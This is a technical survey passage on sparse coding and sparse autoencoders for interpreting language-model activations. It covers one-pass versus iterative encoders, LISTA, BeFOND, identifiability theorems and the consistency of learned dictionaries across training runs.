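Ranzato, LeCun and others trained sparse encoder–decoder networks in 2006 and 2007, one of which let the code differ from the encoder's prediction but penalised the difference. Ng's 2011 lecture notes described a simpler sparse autoencoder that penalised units whose average activity departed from a small target. The k-sparse autoencoder of 2013 replaced such penalties with a fixed number of active units. At the time, researchers mostly judged these networks by how well a classifier performed on their codes.

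In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) tested how much the dictionary and the encoder each contribute to classification accuracy. They combined several ways of learning a dictionary with several encoders and compared the results on three image collections. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of dictionary. Dictionaries of randomly chosen training patches worked about as well as learned ones, and a simple one-pass threshold was often a good encoder.

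Few people would call randomly chosen patches the basic parts of images, so high classification accuracy is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right atoms. The same applies when researchers use classifiers to evaluate SAEs.

### What one pass misses

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, pointed out that the PSD encoder has no competition between atoms. Suppose two atoms are edges at slightly different angles, and a patch contains an edge at the first angle. A solver would activate the first atom and leave the second at zero, since the first already accounts for the edge. A one-pass encoder activates both about equally because it scores each atom independently.

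In the example with three atoms in the plane, biases that silence d₁ and d₂ for one input can fail for another. Thresholds of 0.6 for d₁ and 0.8 for d₂ silence both atoms when x = d₃, but are too low to do so when x = 2d₃. They also silence weak but correct uses of an atom, such as d₁ when x = 0.5d₁.

Letting an encoder's weights differ from the atoms solves part of the problem. The row (1, −0.75) has scores of 1, −0.75 and 0 with the three atoms, so a ReLU unit with this row correctly detects d₁ in any input made from a single atom. No row can do the same for d₃. Because d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, any row with a positive score for d₃ also has a positive score for d₁ or d₂. A large enough coefficient on that atom will push the unit above any fixed threshold, even when the input doesn't contain d₃.

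Rozell and colleagues described a network of competing neurons in 2008, now known as the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). Each unit has an internal state uⱼ, and its output zⱼ is the soft-thresholded value of that state. The states change according to

duⱼ/dt = dⱼ·x − uⱼ − Σₖ (dⱼ·dₖ)zₖ, summing over the other atoms k ≠ j

The inhibition works as in Olshausen and Field's inner loop. When the input is td₃, with t above the threshold λ, the output of d₃ settles at t − λ. The state of d₁ is then 0.6t − 0.6(t − λ) = 0.6λ, and that of d₂ is 0.8λ. Both are below the threshold however large t is, so the threshold can be small. With λ = 0.1, the network also detects the weak input 0.5d₁, with a coefficient of 0.4.

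### LISTA

Gregor and LeCun added this kind of competition to a trained encoder. They started from ISTA, whose update can be rearranged as

z ← S_θ(Wx + Qz), with W = ηDᵀ, Q = I − ηDᵀD and θ = ηλ

The matrix Q sets how strongly atoms inhibit each other. Learned ISTA, or LISTA, keeps the formula but learns W, Q and the thresholds θ. Gregor and LeCun unrolled a fixed number of rounds into the layers of a network, with the same parameters in every layer. They used a conventional solver to compute the optimal codes of the training data for a fixed dictionary, then trained the network by gradient descent to reproduce those codes.

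A hand-made example shows how changing Q can reduce the number of rounds. For x = 2d₃ and λ = 0.3, ISTA took 30 rounds to eliminate d₁ and d₂. Suppose instead that W = Dᵀ, θ = 0.3, and Q has only two non-zero entries, −0.6 and −0.8, through which d₃ inhibits d₁ and d₂. Thresholding Wx gives the starting code (0.9, 1.3, 1.7). One round then gives (0, 0, 1.7), the code to which ISTA converges.

The same network does badly on x = 2d₁. The correct code is (1.7, 0, 0), but one round gives (1.16, −0.42, 0.9). These parameters would suit data in which d₃ is common and d₁ is rare.

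According to Moreau and Bruna (2016), ISTA and FISTA do not exploit the distribution of the inputs. LISTA does, and Gregor and LeCun explain that it can be faster because it only has to work for inputs like those in its training data. They do not guarantee that running it for more iterations than it was trained for would bring it closer to the optimal code.

A second version of their network imitates coordinate descent, which changes one coefficient at a time. It reached the same error as the original algorithm with a tenth of the computation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that LISTA typically needs 10 to 20 layers to match the accuracy that FISTA reaches in more than 100 iterations.

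An ordinary SAE omits the competition matrix Q, which would require a lot of computation for a language model. With 16,384 atoms, Q would have about seven times as many entries as the encoder matrix of an SAE for 2,304-dimensional activations.

### A proof that one pass is not enough

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even when a solver could. Suppose a dictionary has p atoms in m dimensions, with p greater than m, and any two atoms may occur together. Take an encoder of the form ReLU(Wx) and let V = WD. The entry Vᵢⱼ is then the score of atom i when the input is one unit of atom j. For non-negative codes, the argument has four steps:

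1. When x = dᵢ, the coefficient of atom i must be 1, so Vᵢᵢ = 1.
2. When x = dᵢ + dⱼ, the coefficient of atom i must still be 1. Its score is now Vᵢᵢ + Vᵢⱼ, so Vᵢⱼ = 0.
3. This holds for every pair, so V is the identity matrix, which has rank p.
4. V is the product of W and D, and D has only m rows, so the rank of V is at most m. Since m is less than p, no such encoder exists.

Adding a bias does not help if coefficients can have any size. When the input is t units of dᵢ, tVᵢᵢ plus the bias must equal t. This holds for every positive t only if the bias is zero.

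The theorem shows that some codes will be wrong, but not how many or by how much. It also requires exact coefficients, so an encoder could select the right atoms and still fail to meet its standard. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier theorems show a one-pass encoder can recover most codes with high probability, if its weights start close to the true dictionary and the codes come from a suitable random distribution. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several rounds, such as LISTA.

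Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a related result for noisy data in which each atom is either present or absent. If an atom overlaps another without being parallel to it, the exact probability that it is present cannot be a function of one weighted sum of the input, because the effect of a piece of evidence depends on the rest of the input. For example, wet grass suggests that a sprinkler was on, but much less strongly if the roof is wet too, since rain would explain both. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, and BatchTopK encoders with a fixed threshold, but not TopK encoders, where an atom's activity also depends on the other atoms' scores.

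### Measuring the gap

O'Neill and colleagues estimated the amortisation gap on artificial data with 16 atoms in eight dimensions and three atoms active at a time. They scored codes by the *mean correlation coefficient*, which pairs each true atom with a learned one and averages the absolute correlations between their coefficients. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale.

When both were trained on the true codes, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-pass encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions. When the encoders had the true dictionary instead, the hidden-layer encoder again did better, by nearly 10%, but solving for each code separately did best.

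When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the SAE. The SAE also learned a dictionary about 10% worse than those learned by sparse coding and the hidden-layer network. In this experiment, the SAE's weaker encoder was associated with worse atoms as well as worse codes.

They then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms each on GPT-2 Small's activations over 406 million tokens of text. They tested a language model's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen atoms per method, following the approach of Bricken and colleagues but scoring with F1.

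| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active atoms per token | Dead atoms | Median description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The LCA count leaves out coefficients below 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues attribute LCA's low description score to poor tuning, but have no explanation for the hidden-layer network's high score. That network is an amortised encoder, so its advantage does not show that solving for each code would make atoms easier to interpret. The scores are based only on passages that activated an atom strongly, which can make an atom seem more consistent than it is.

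### Whether a solver can be too strong

The three-atom example illustrates Bricken and colleagues' worry that an iterative method might find features the network cannot access. For x = d₃, a solver gives d₁ a coefficient of zero. But a neuron in the next layer whose input weights are d₁ receives 0.6, the same input it would receive if the activation were 0.6d₁. The solver's code may correctly describe how the activation arose, but the neuron cannot distinguish the two activations.

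O'Neill and colleagues call one-pass encoders overly restrictive, because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP layers. LISTA gives another reason to doubt the restriction, since a few layers of weighted sums and thresholds can approximate a solver, and a transformer has similar components. A network with several layers remaining could therefore make distinctions that a single neuron can't, though it may not.

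The hidden-layer network's high description scores don't resolve Bricken and colleagues' worry about features that the interpreted model cannot access, because the scores don't depend on whether that model uses a feature. Interventions are a better test, since changing a feature the model cannot access should have no specific effect on its behaviour. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) ran this test on Pythia-160M in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. According to Vafaii and colleagues' summary, codes that relied less on the encoder, or not at all, generally had higher intervention scores. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, but a successful intervention doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature.

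### The encoder or the dictionary

Sun, Wang and Hu argue that the shared encoder causes several problems in SAEs, including dead atoms and features that split or absorb one another. Making the codes sparser typically made several of these problems worse, while relying less on a shared encoder significantly improved many of the measures. They also propose a compromise, LocA-SAE, which groups related atoms to avoid the full computation needed to solve for each code.

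According to the summary by Vafaii and colleagues, the improvements were uneven. Refining the codes with ISTA improved reconstruction, but for BatchTopK SAEs it barely changed how well a classifier could use them. Removing the encoder increased the number of dead atoms in one type of SAE. LocA-SAE eliminated dead atoms on Gemma, but a classifier did worse with its codes than with those of a standard SAE.

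Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the explanation by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing only its encoder with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, this change should have greatly improved the codes. On artificial data with ten active atoms per point, the SAE's own codes and the FISTA codes both had mean correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Classical dictionary learning, which used FISTA during training as well, reached about 0.75 to 0.95. They conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, because better inference cannot compensate for atoms that point in the wrong directions.

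TopK was an exception on small problems. With 100 true atoms, its dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true one, and its own encoder reached a correlation of about 0.87. Classical dictionary learning initialised with the TopK dictionary reached a correlation of 0.94 within five rounds, while a random start needed about 50.

More data did not bring the SAEs up to the level of classical dictionary learning. With 100 atoms, classical dictionary learning improved from about 0.5 with 100 training points to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 points, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse as the data increased.

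With 5,000 atoms, neither approach found the right directions. TopK activated about the right number of atoms, but only 3% of them were correct. The experiments that varied the number of atoms used only 5,000 training points, so with ten atoms active per point, each of the 5,000 atoms appeared only about ten times. This is far below the quadratic requirement that Valentin and colleagues cite, so the failure may be weak evidence about SAEs trained on millions of activations.

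Amortised inference may still cause the problem, even though the damage is in the dictionary. In their appendix, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that replacing the encoder consistently improved the codes somewhat, with the largest gains on new combinations of atoms. More importantly, replacing an encoder after training cannot undo its effect on the dictionary during training. A gradient step changes an atom according to the codes in which it is active, so wrong codes push atoms in wrong directions. Vafaii and colleagues make this point, and it is consistent with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that better encoders came with better dictionaries.

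### Probing and new combinations

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. In 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE codes with probes on raw activations and found no consistent advantage for those on SAE codes. If SAE atoms correspond to a network's concepts, one might expect SAE codes to make concepts easier to detect, especially on data unlike the training set.

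Barin-Pacela and colleagues respond that the result counts against SAEs but not sparse coding. A label can depend linearly on the code without depending linearly on the activation. If each input in the three-atom example uses one atom with a coefficient between 1 and 2, whether d₃ is active can be read directly from its coefficient. But the activation (0.6, 0.8), which comes from d₃, lies inside the quadrilateral with corners (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), which come from the other two atoms, so no straight line separates the inputs with d₃ from the others.

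They tested this on artificial data by changing which atoms occurred together. The first atom appeared only with atoms from the first half of the dictionary during training, and only with atoms from the second half during testing. The task was to tell whether the first atom's coefficient exceeded 0.5. With 100 atoms and enough data, classifiers using codes from classical dictionary learning were right 88% of the time, compared with 68% for probes on the raw activations. Classifiers using SAE codes did worse than the probes. An encoder trained on one set of combinations is limited in the same way as the hand-made LISTA network, whose parameters suited only one kind of input.

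The differences were much smaller on language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight text-classification datasets.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Codes from classical dictionary learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, classical dictionary learning did better than a TopK SAE on all eight datasets and better than raw activations on six. Its average advantage over raw activations was less than 0.2 percentage points on both models. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about large SAEs. The datasets also don't withhold known combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is untested on natural text.

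These results give little reason to use a sparse code if the goal is only to detect a known concept. The argument for sparse coding depends more on finding concepts that nobody has labelled, and on changing one concept without disturbing others.

### BeFOND

In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues, among them Bruno Olshausen, proposed a model that removes the encoder and also changes how the dictionary learns. In BeFOND, each atom is either present or absent, and its length determines how much it contributes. For each input, the model estimates the probability rⱼ that atom j is present. This probability is a sigmoid function of a state uⱼ, which in the basic version changes according to

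duⱼ/dt = (1/ν)(dⱼ·x − ½‖dⱼ‖² − Σₖ (dⱼ·dₖ)rₖ) − β(uⱼ − u⁰ⱼ), summing over k ≠ j

Here ν is the noise variance, assumed equal in all dimensions, and u⁰ⱼ reflects how common the atom is. The last term pulls the state back towards u⁰ⱼ with strength β. The atoms compete through the sum. For x = d₃, the first two terms in the bracket add up to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three atoms, so all three initially become more likely. Once d₃ is almost certainly present, its term in the sum subtracts 0.6 from the first atom's value and 0.8 from the second's, leaving −0.5 for both.

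The second change concerns rare atoms. Under ordinary gradient descent, an atom that is active on one token in 10,000 learns about 100 times more slowly than one active on one token in 100. BeFOND instead uses a *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probability distribution. The dictionary update is

D ← D + η(⟨xrᵀ⟩ − DE)E₀⁻¹

E contains the average products of pairs of code entries under the inferred probabilities, and E₀ contains the same averages under the model's prior. If the two agree, every atom approaches its best value at the same rate, however rarely it is used. If η is also 1, the formula becomes ⟨xrᵀ⟩E⁻¹, which is MOD's least-squares solution with probabilities in place of fixed codes.

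On artificial data with 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, BeFOND recovered the atoms better than every SAE tested and detected the rarest quarter of them better. In a separate experiment, removing the competition between atoms made dictionary recovery worse as the atoms overlapped more. This supports the view that poor inference during training damages the dictionary.

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with up to 524,288 atoms and 50 million tokens. They used two tests from SAEBench: single-atom sparse probing, averaged over 113 tasks, and RAVEL, which tests attribute–value entanglement and gives higher scores for more selective changes. The table shows the results for the largest dictionaries. For each test, it includes the best SAE trained on 50 million tokens and Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs that Google released in 2024.

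| Method | Training tokens | Single-atom accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best SAE with the same data | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative inference, ordinary optimiser | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's single-atom accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the data Gemma Scope used. Its scores also kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,384 atoms, while those of the SAEs mostly levelled off. The method in the last row also solves for each code but trains its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. It did worse than the SAEs, so removing the encoder is not enough by itself to outperform them.

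The improvement on RAVEL is substantial. It is also relevant to the worry about solvers that are too strong, because atoms found by iterative inference had more specific effects on the model. Detection improved by only 1.5 percentage points. When the classifier could use five atoms instead of one, the methods differed less in accuracy, and their ranking on other measures changed with dictionary size.

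All these results come from a new preprint by the researchers who designed the method, and the language-model tests cover one layer of one small model. The comparison with Gemma Scope is not fully controlled, because BeFOND used rescaled activations while the older SAEs kept their original preprocessing. Some of the supporting evidence comes from the same researchers. David Klindt co-wrote the papers by O'Neill and by Barin-Pacela, and David Chanin helped create the artificial benchmark.

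Vafaii and colleagues say BeFOND's main limitation is how much computation it needs, because it takes ten inference steps for each activation in the Gemma evaluation and its dictionary update requires more computation. Using 160 times fewer tokens than Gemma Scope therefore doesn't mean using 160 times less computation.

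## Whether the dictionary can be recovered: theorems and repeated training runs

Researchers can compare the learned atoms with the true ones when they test on artificial data. They can't do this for a language model, so they have to ask whether the activations determine a dictionary and whether training would find it.

A dictionary is *identifiable* if the data determine it up to the order and sign of its atoms. Suppose the data are X = DZ, where each atom has length 1 and each code has at most k active atoms. D is identifiable if every other dictionary that reproduces X under the same constraints contains the same atoms, possibly reordered or with some signs flipped. If atoms can have any length, their scale is undetermined too.

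Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, distinguish whether the true dictionary is the only solution from whether an efficient algorithm will find it. Even if it is the only solution, an algorithm may not find it, because training can stop at a dictionary that fits the data badly.

### Why varied supports determine the atoms

A single data point can have several equally sparse codes, but many data points together can still determine the dictionary. For example, if every data point combines two of three independent atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ in three dimensions, the data lie on three planes through the origin, one for each pair of atoms. The plane containing d₁ and d₂ meets the plane containing d₁ and d₃ in a line along d₁. The other two intersections give the directions of d₂ and d₃.

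This works only if the atoms occur in different combinations. If d₁ and d₂ always occurred together, the data would determine their plane but not the two directions within it. It also requires enough points to recognise each plane. Any two points lie on some plane through the origin, so a third point on the same plane is the first evidence that the plane comes from a pair of atoms.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version that covers overcomplete dictionaries. They assume that no two different codes with at most k active atoms produce the same data point, which is the condition that the spark is greater than 2k. Let C be the number of possible supports of size k. Their proof uses kC suitably varied data points for each support:

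1. Suppose another dictionary also reproduces all the data with k active atoms per point. Its codes have only C possible supports, so at least k of the kC points from one original support must share a support in the new dictionary.
2. Those k points span the whole subspace of the original support, so the two supports span the same subspace.
3. Every original support therefore has a counterpart in the new dictionary. Comparing how the subspaces intersect then matches the individual atoms.

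With randomly drawn coefficients, k + 1 points per support are enough. The K-SVD test, with 30 atoms and seven active at a time, has about 2 million possible supports, so the theorem's guarantee would require about 16 million points. K-SVD recovered nearly all the atoms from only 1,000 points when there was little noise. For 16,384 atoms with 40 active, the guarantee would require more than 10¹²⁰ points. This many points is sufficient but clearly not necessary, so the theorem shows that sparse data can determine an overcomplete dictionary, but not how much data would be needed for a language model.

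Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment on natural images, which satisfy the assumptions only approximately. A random matrix compressed 16 × 16 patches to half as many dimensions before sparse coding. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the coefficients with the original patches gave the familiar Gabor-like patterns. This is encouraging for work on superposition, where a network may have compressed many sparse features into fewer dimensions.

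### Algorithms with guarantees

Spielman and colleagues studied square dictionaries, with m atoms in m dimensions, and data without noise. In their model, each coefficient is independently non-zero with the same small probability. They proved that the true dictionary is very likely to be the only solution once the number of data points exceeds a constant times m log m. When each atom is rare, far fewer data points would not be enough, because some atoms would probably never appear.

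The argument is based on the rows of Z rather than its columns. Row j lists how much of atom j each data point contains, and most of its entries are zero. Combining two rows gives more non-zero entries than either row has alone, because two atoms seldom occur in the same data points. The rows of Z are therefore the sparsest weighted sums of the data's dimensions. An algorithm can search for them by solving a linear program that minimises the L1 norm of such sums.

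The algorithm's guarantee is weaker than the uniqueness result because it requires about m² log² m data points, with at most about √m active atoms in each. For m = 2,304, ignoring constants, about 18,000 points are enough to make the dictionary unique, but the algorithm's guarantee requires about 320 million, with at most about 48 active atoms in each. Spielman and colleagues conjectured that m log m points would be enough for the algorithm too.

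The method doesn't extend directly to SAEs, because if there are more atoms than dimensions, at most m of the rows of Z can be weighted sums of the data's dimensions.

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gave an algorithm that recovers an overcomplete dictionary in polynomial time and tolerates Gaussian noise. It allows nearly as many active atoms as the best methods can handle when the dictionary is already known. The atoms must be incoherent, meaning no two overlap by more than μ/√m for some modest μ.

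Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* that simple methods that alternate between updating codes and atoms outperformed the algorithms with guarantees in practice. They improved on the earlier guarantees with an efficient algorithm that works almost up to the theoretical limit for incoherent dictionaries.

### Where activations may break the assumptions

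Language model activations may violate the assumptions of these theorems in at least four ways:

- **The number of atoms is unknown.** Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs with 160 atoms on artificial data made from 80. The learned atoms matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with only 0.77, because several learned atoms could serve equally well for one true atom. With 80 learned atoms and 800 true ones, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60.
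- **Features are correlated.** The random models make atoms independent, whereas in text some concepts nearly always occur together. The data may then never separate them.
- **Atoms may be coherent.** Related concepts may have similar directions, and a few very similar pairs are enough to invalidate a guarantee based on the largest overlap.
- **Reconstruction is incomplete.** Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to algorithms that reproduce the data exactly, and SAEs leave some error.

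Breaking an assumption doesn't mean that recovery fails, only that the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Training twice and comparing

To test recovery without knowing the true dictionary, researchers train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights and compare their atoms. If the data determined the dictionary and training always found it, the two runs would agree.

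The usual comparison pairs each atom in one dictionary with exactly one atom in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. For two dictionaries of p atoms each, all of length 1, Song and colleagues report the average

(1/p) Σⱼ |dⱼ · d′π(j)|

where π(j) is the partner of atom j. The mean max cosine similarity that Sharkey and colleagues used would let several atoms share a partner.

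Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted an atom as shared between two runs only if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights both matched it with the same atom in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs of a TopK SAE with about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their atoms. Two runs of an SAE with 32,768 atoms on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%.

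The disagreement persisted with more runs. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these atoms were easy to interpret, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same atom. For example, one atom responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with the atom matched to it in another run was only 0.10.

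Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues argue that much higher consistency is possible. Their TopK SAEs reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 on the same model.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from Pythia-160M | output of the sixth MLP | residual stream, layer 8 |
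| Atoms | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Result | 42% of atoms shared | average cosine of 0.80 |

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because one is the share of atoms above a threshold and the other is an average. An average cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so many of the matches could be imperfect. But the different measures can't explain the whole difference. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, even the atoms with the same partner under both pairings had an average cosine of only 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33.

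Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, which tends to increase agreement, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Their figure is what an SAE can reach when carefully tuned for agreement, and one tuned only for reconstruction could well score lower. Paulo and Belrose trained for longer and found that longer training increases agreement, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

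The results also conflict on which encoder is more consistent. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent. They attribute the ReLU SAE's lower score partly to its many rarely active atoms, which match poorly. The two studies used different models, settings and measures, so the conflict remains unresolved.

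Rare atoms were also less consistent in the TopK SAE. Atoms active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. Partners with higher cosines also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of partners' descriptions from 1 to 10, the pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7 and those with the highest averaged 8.3. An average over the whole dictionary can therefore hide poor agreement on rare concepts, including rare behaviours that matter for safety.

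Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. They argue that training encourages the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. One of these is a *round-trip property*: decoding a code into an activation and then encoding that activation returns the original code. But O'Neill and colleagues use a rank argument to show that no one-pass encoder can do this for every code with two or more active atoms when the dictionary is overcomplete. Training can only approximate the property, so the theorem makes consistent dictionaries plausible but doesn't guarantee them.

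### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Two SAEs could learn the same dictionary and still describe an activation differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this can happen even with equally good reconstruction. Their proof constructs a dictionary in which two different pairs of atoms span the same plane. For example, the plane may contain

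d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

The point (1, 1) is the sum of d₁ and d₂. It is also the sum of d₃ and d₄, each multiplied by about 0.75. One encoder could always use the first pair and another the second. Both would reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly with two atoms, but they would share no active atoms.

The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, so researchers should compare codes as well as atoms. It doesn't show that trained SAEs learn these dictionaries or that a one-pass encoder could produce both sets of codes.

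To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues adapt the restricted isometry property, which requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code. Their *approximate restricted isometry property* applies this requirement only to codes whose atoms all belong to the combined supports of two inputs. Two very similar atoms therefore do not violate this property if they never appear in the same combined support.

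Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with this property learn nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if four further conditions hold:

- For each atom, some pair of inputs has that atom and no other in common.
- Any two atoms can occur in separate inputs whose supports don't overlap.
- The coefficients vary enough within each support.
- The reconstruction error is small on every input.

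The proof follows the geometry of the three planes. A support in one SAE must span nearly the same subspace as some support in the other, and the intersection of two such subspaces identifies an atom. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the researchers found that their original third condition was too weak and replaced it.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. With 40 active atoms and activations of length 1, the bound in the proof requires an error of less than 0.007 even in the most favourable case. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia had mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179, so a typical error had a length of about 0.4. The theorem shows which properties favour agreement, but it doesn't apply to these SAEs.

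### The identifiable sparse autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time:

1. AbsTopK replaces TopK, which allows negative coefficients.
2. A penalty discourages overlap within the groups of atoms most likely to be active together. Adding it gives the *identifiable SAE*, or iSAE.
3. An encoder modelled on LISTA computes the code in five rounds instead of one. The result is the iSAE-ME, for "multistep encoding".

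The penalty approximates the average of

(1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², summing over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S

where |S| is the number of atoms in the group. For perpendicular atoms it is zero. For the three-atom dictionary in the plane, with overlaps of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, it is 2 × (0.36 + 0.64)/3 ≈ 0.67. During training, the group for each input consists of the 2k atoms with the largest scores in absolute value.

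Each SAE had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active atoms per input. To compare codes from two runs, Nelson and colleagues matched the atoms between runs and divided the number active in both by the number active in either. If two codes of 40 atoms share 23, the overlap is 23/57, or about 0.40. The artificial data in the table came from 4,096 random atoms with positive and negative coefficients.

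| SAE | Artificial: atom cosine | Artificial: support overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: atom cosine | Pythia: support overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the full set of changes makes both atoms and codes almost perfectly reproducible. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TopK, which would need 8,192 non-negative atoms to represent 4,096 signed ones. Comparing AbsTopK with iSAE-ME is more informative. When orthogonal matching pursuit replaced the AbsTopK encoder, the support overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder rather than the dictionary.

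On Pythia, no variant improved on TopK in both reconstruction and agreement between runs. AbsTopK had the most consistent atoms and codes, but its reconstruction was slightly worse than TopK's. The penalty reduced the encoder's support overlap from 0.631 to 0.526 but raised the overlap for codes found by orthogonal matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472. The five-round encoder had the best reconstruction but the least consistent codes.

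The penalty helped more on DINOv2, a vision model, where it raised the encoder's support overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement on real activations comes largely from training runs stopping at different solutions. They also note that 4,096 atoms may be too few. On Pythia, the more consistent SAEs were no better at detecting known concepts. All four had a sparse probing accuracy of about 0.91.

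### When a sparse autoencoder recovers the features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an SAE with no biases, no L1 penalty, and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They assume that the true features are non-negative and occur independently, and that the directions of features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. They prove that the true directions then give the lowest possible reconstruction loss, although the codes can still be wrong.

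In one example, three features have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and their directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. The activation is (0.17, 0.3), and the SAE's code is (0.3, 0, 0), which omits the second and third features.

Part of this error comes from the activation. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every feature leaves the activation unchanged, and no method could tell (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) from (0.4, 0.2, 0). The rest comes from the encoder, because a solver could find the code (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reproduces the activation exactly and preserves the second feature.

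Cui and colleagues also prove that the SAE recovers the features exactly in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input contains at most one feature. If the number of atoms is also correct, the solution is unique up to order. SAEs trained on large language models are far from this limit because they use many atoms per token.

### Zero error with the wrong atoms, and false minima

Even when each input contains only one feature, the learned dictionary may be wrong. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders under nearly this condition. They show that when there are more atoms than features, some solutions have zero reconstruction error without recovering any feature.

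A small example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three atoms along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first feature is half the sum of the first two atoms, and the second is half the sum of the first and third. A ReLU encoder with these atoms as its rows activates the right pair for each feature, so the reconstruction is perfect even though no atom points along either feature.

This solution uses two atoms when one would be enough. If atoms have length 1, an L1 penalty would penalize it more, since its L1 norm is 1.41 instead of 1. A TopK SAE couldn't produce it with k = 1 but could with k = 2. Setting k above the true number of active features can therefore let wrong dictionaries fit perfectly.

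Training can also fail by stopping at a *spurious partial minimum*. At such a point, a better solution exists, but changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the loss without changing which features activate which atoms. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features and two atoms, at most one of which can be active at a time. The first atom is (0.5, 0.5), with encoder row (1, 1), and the second is never active.

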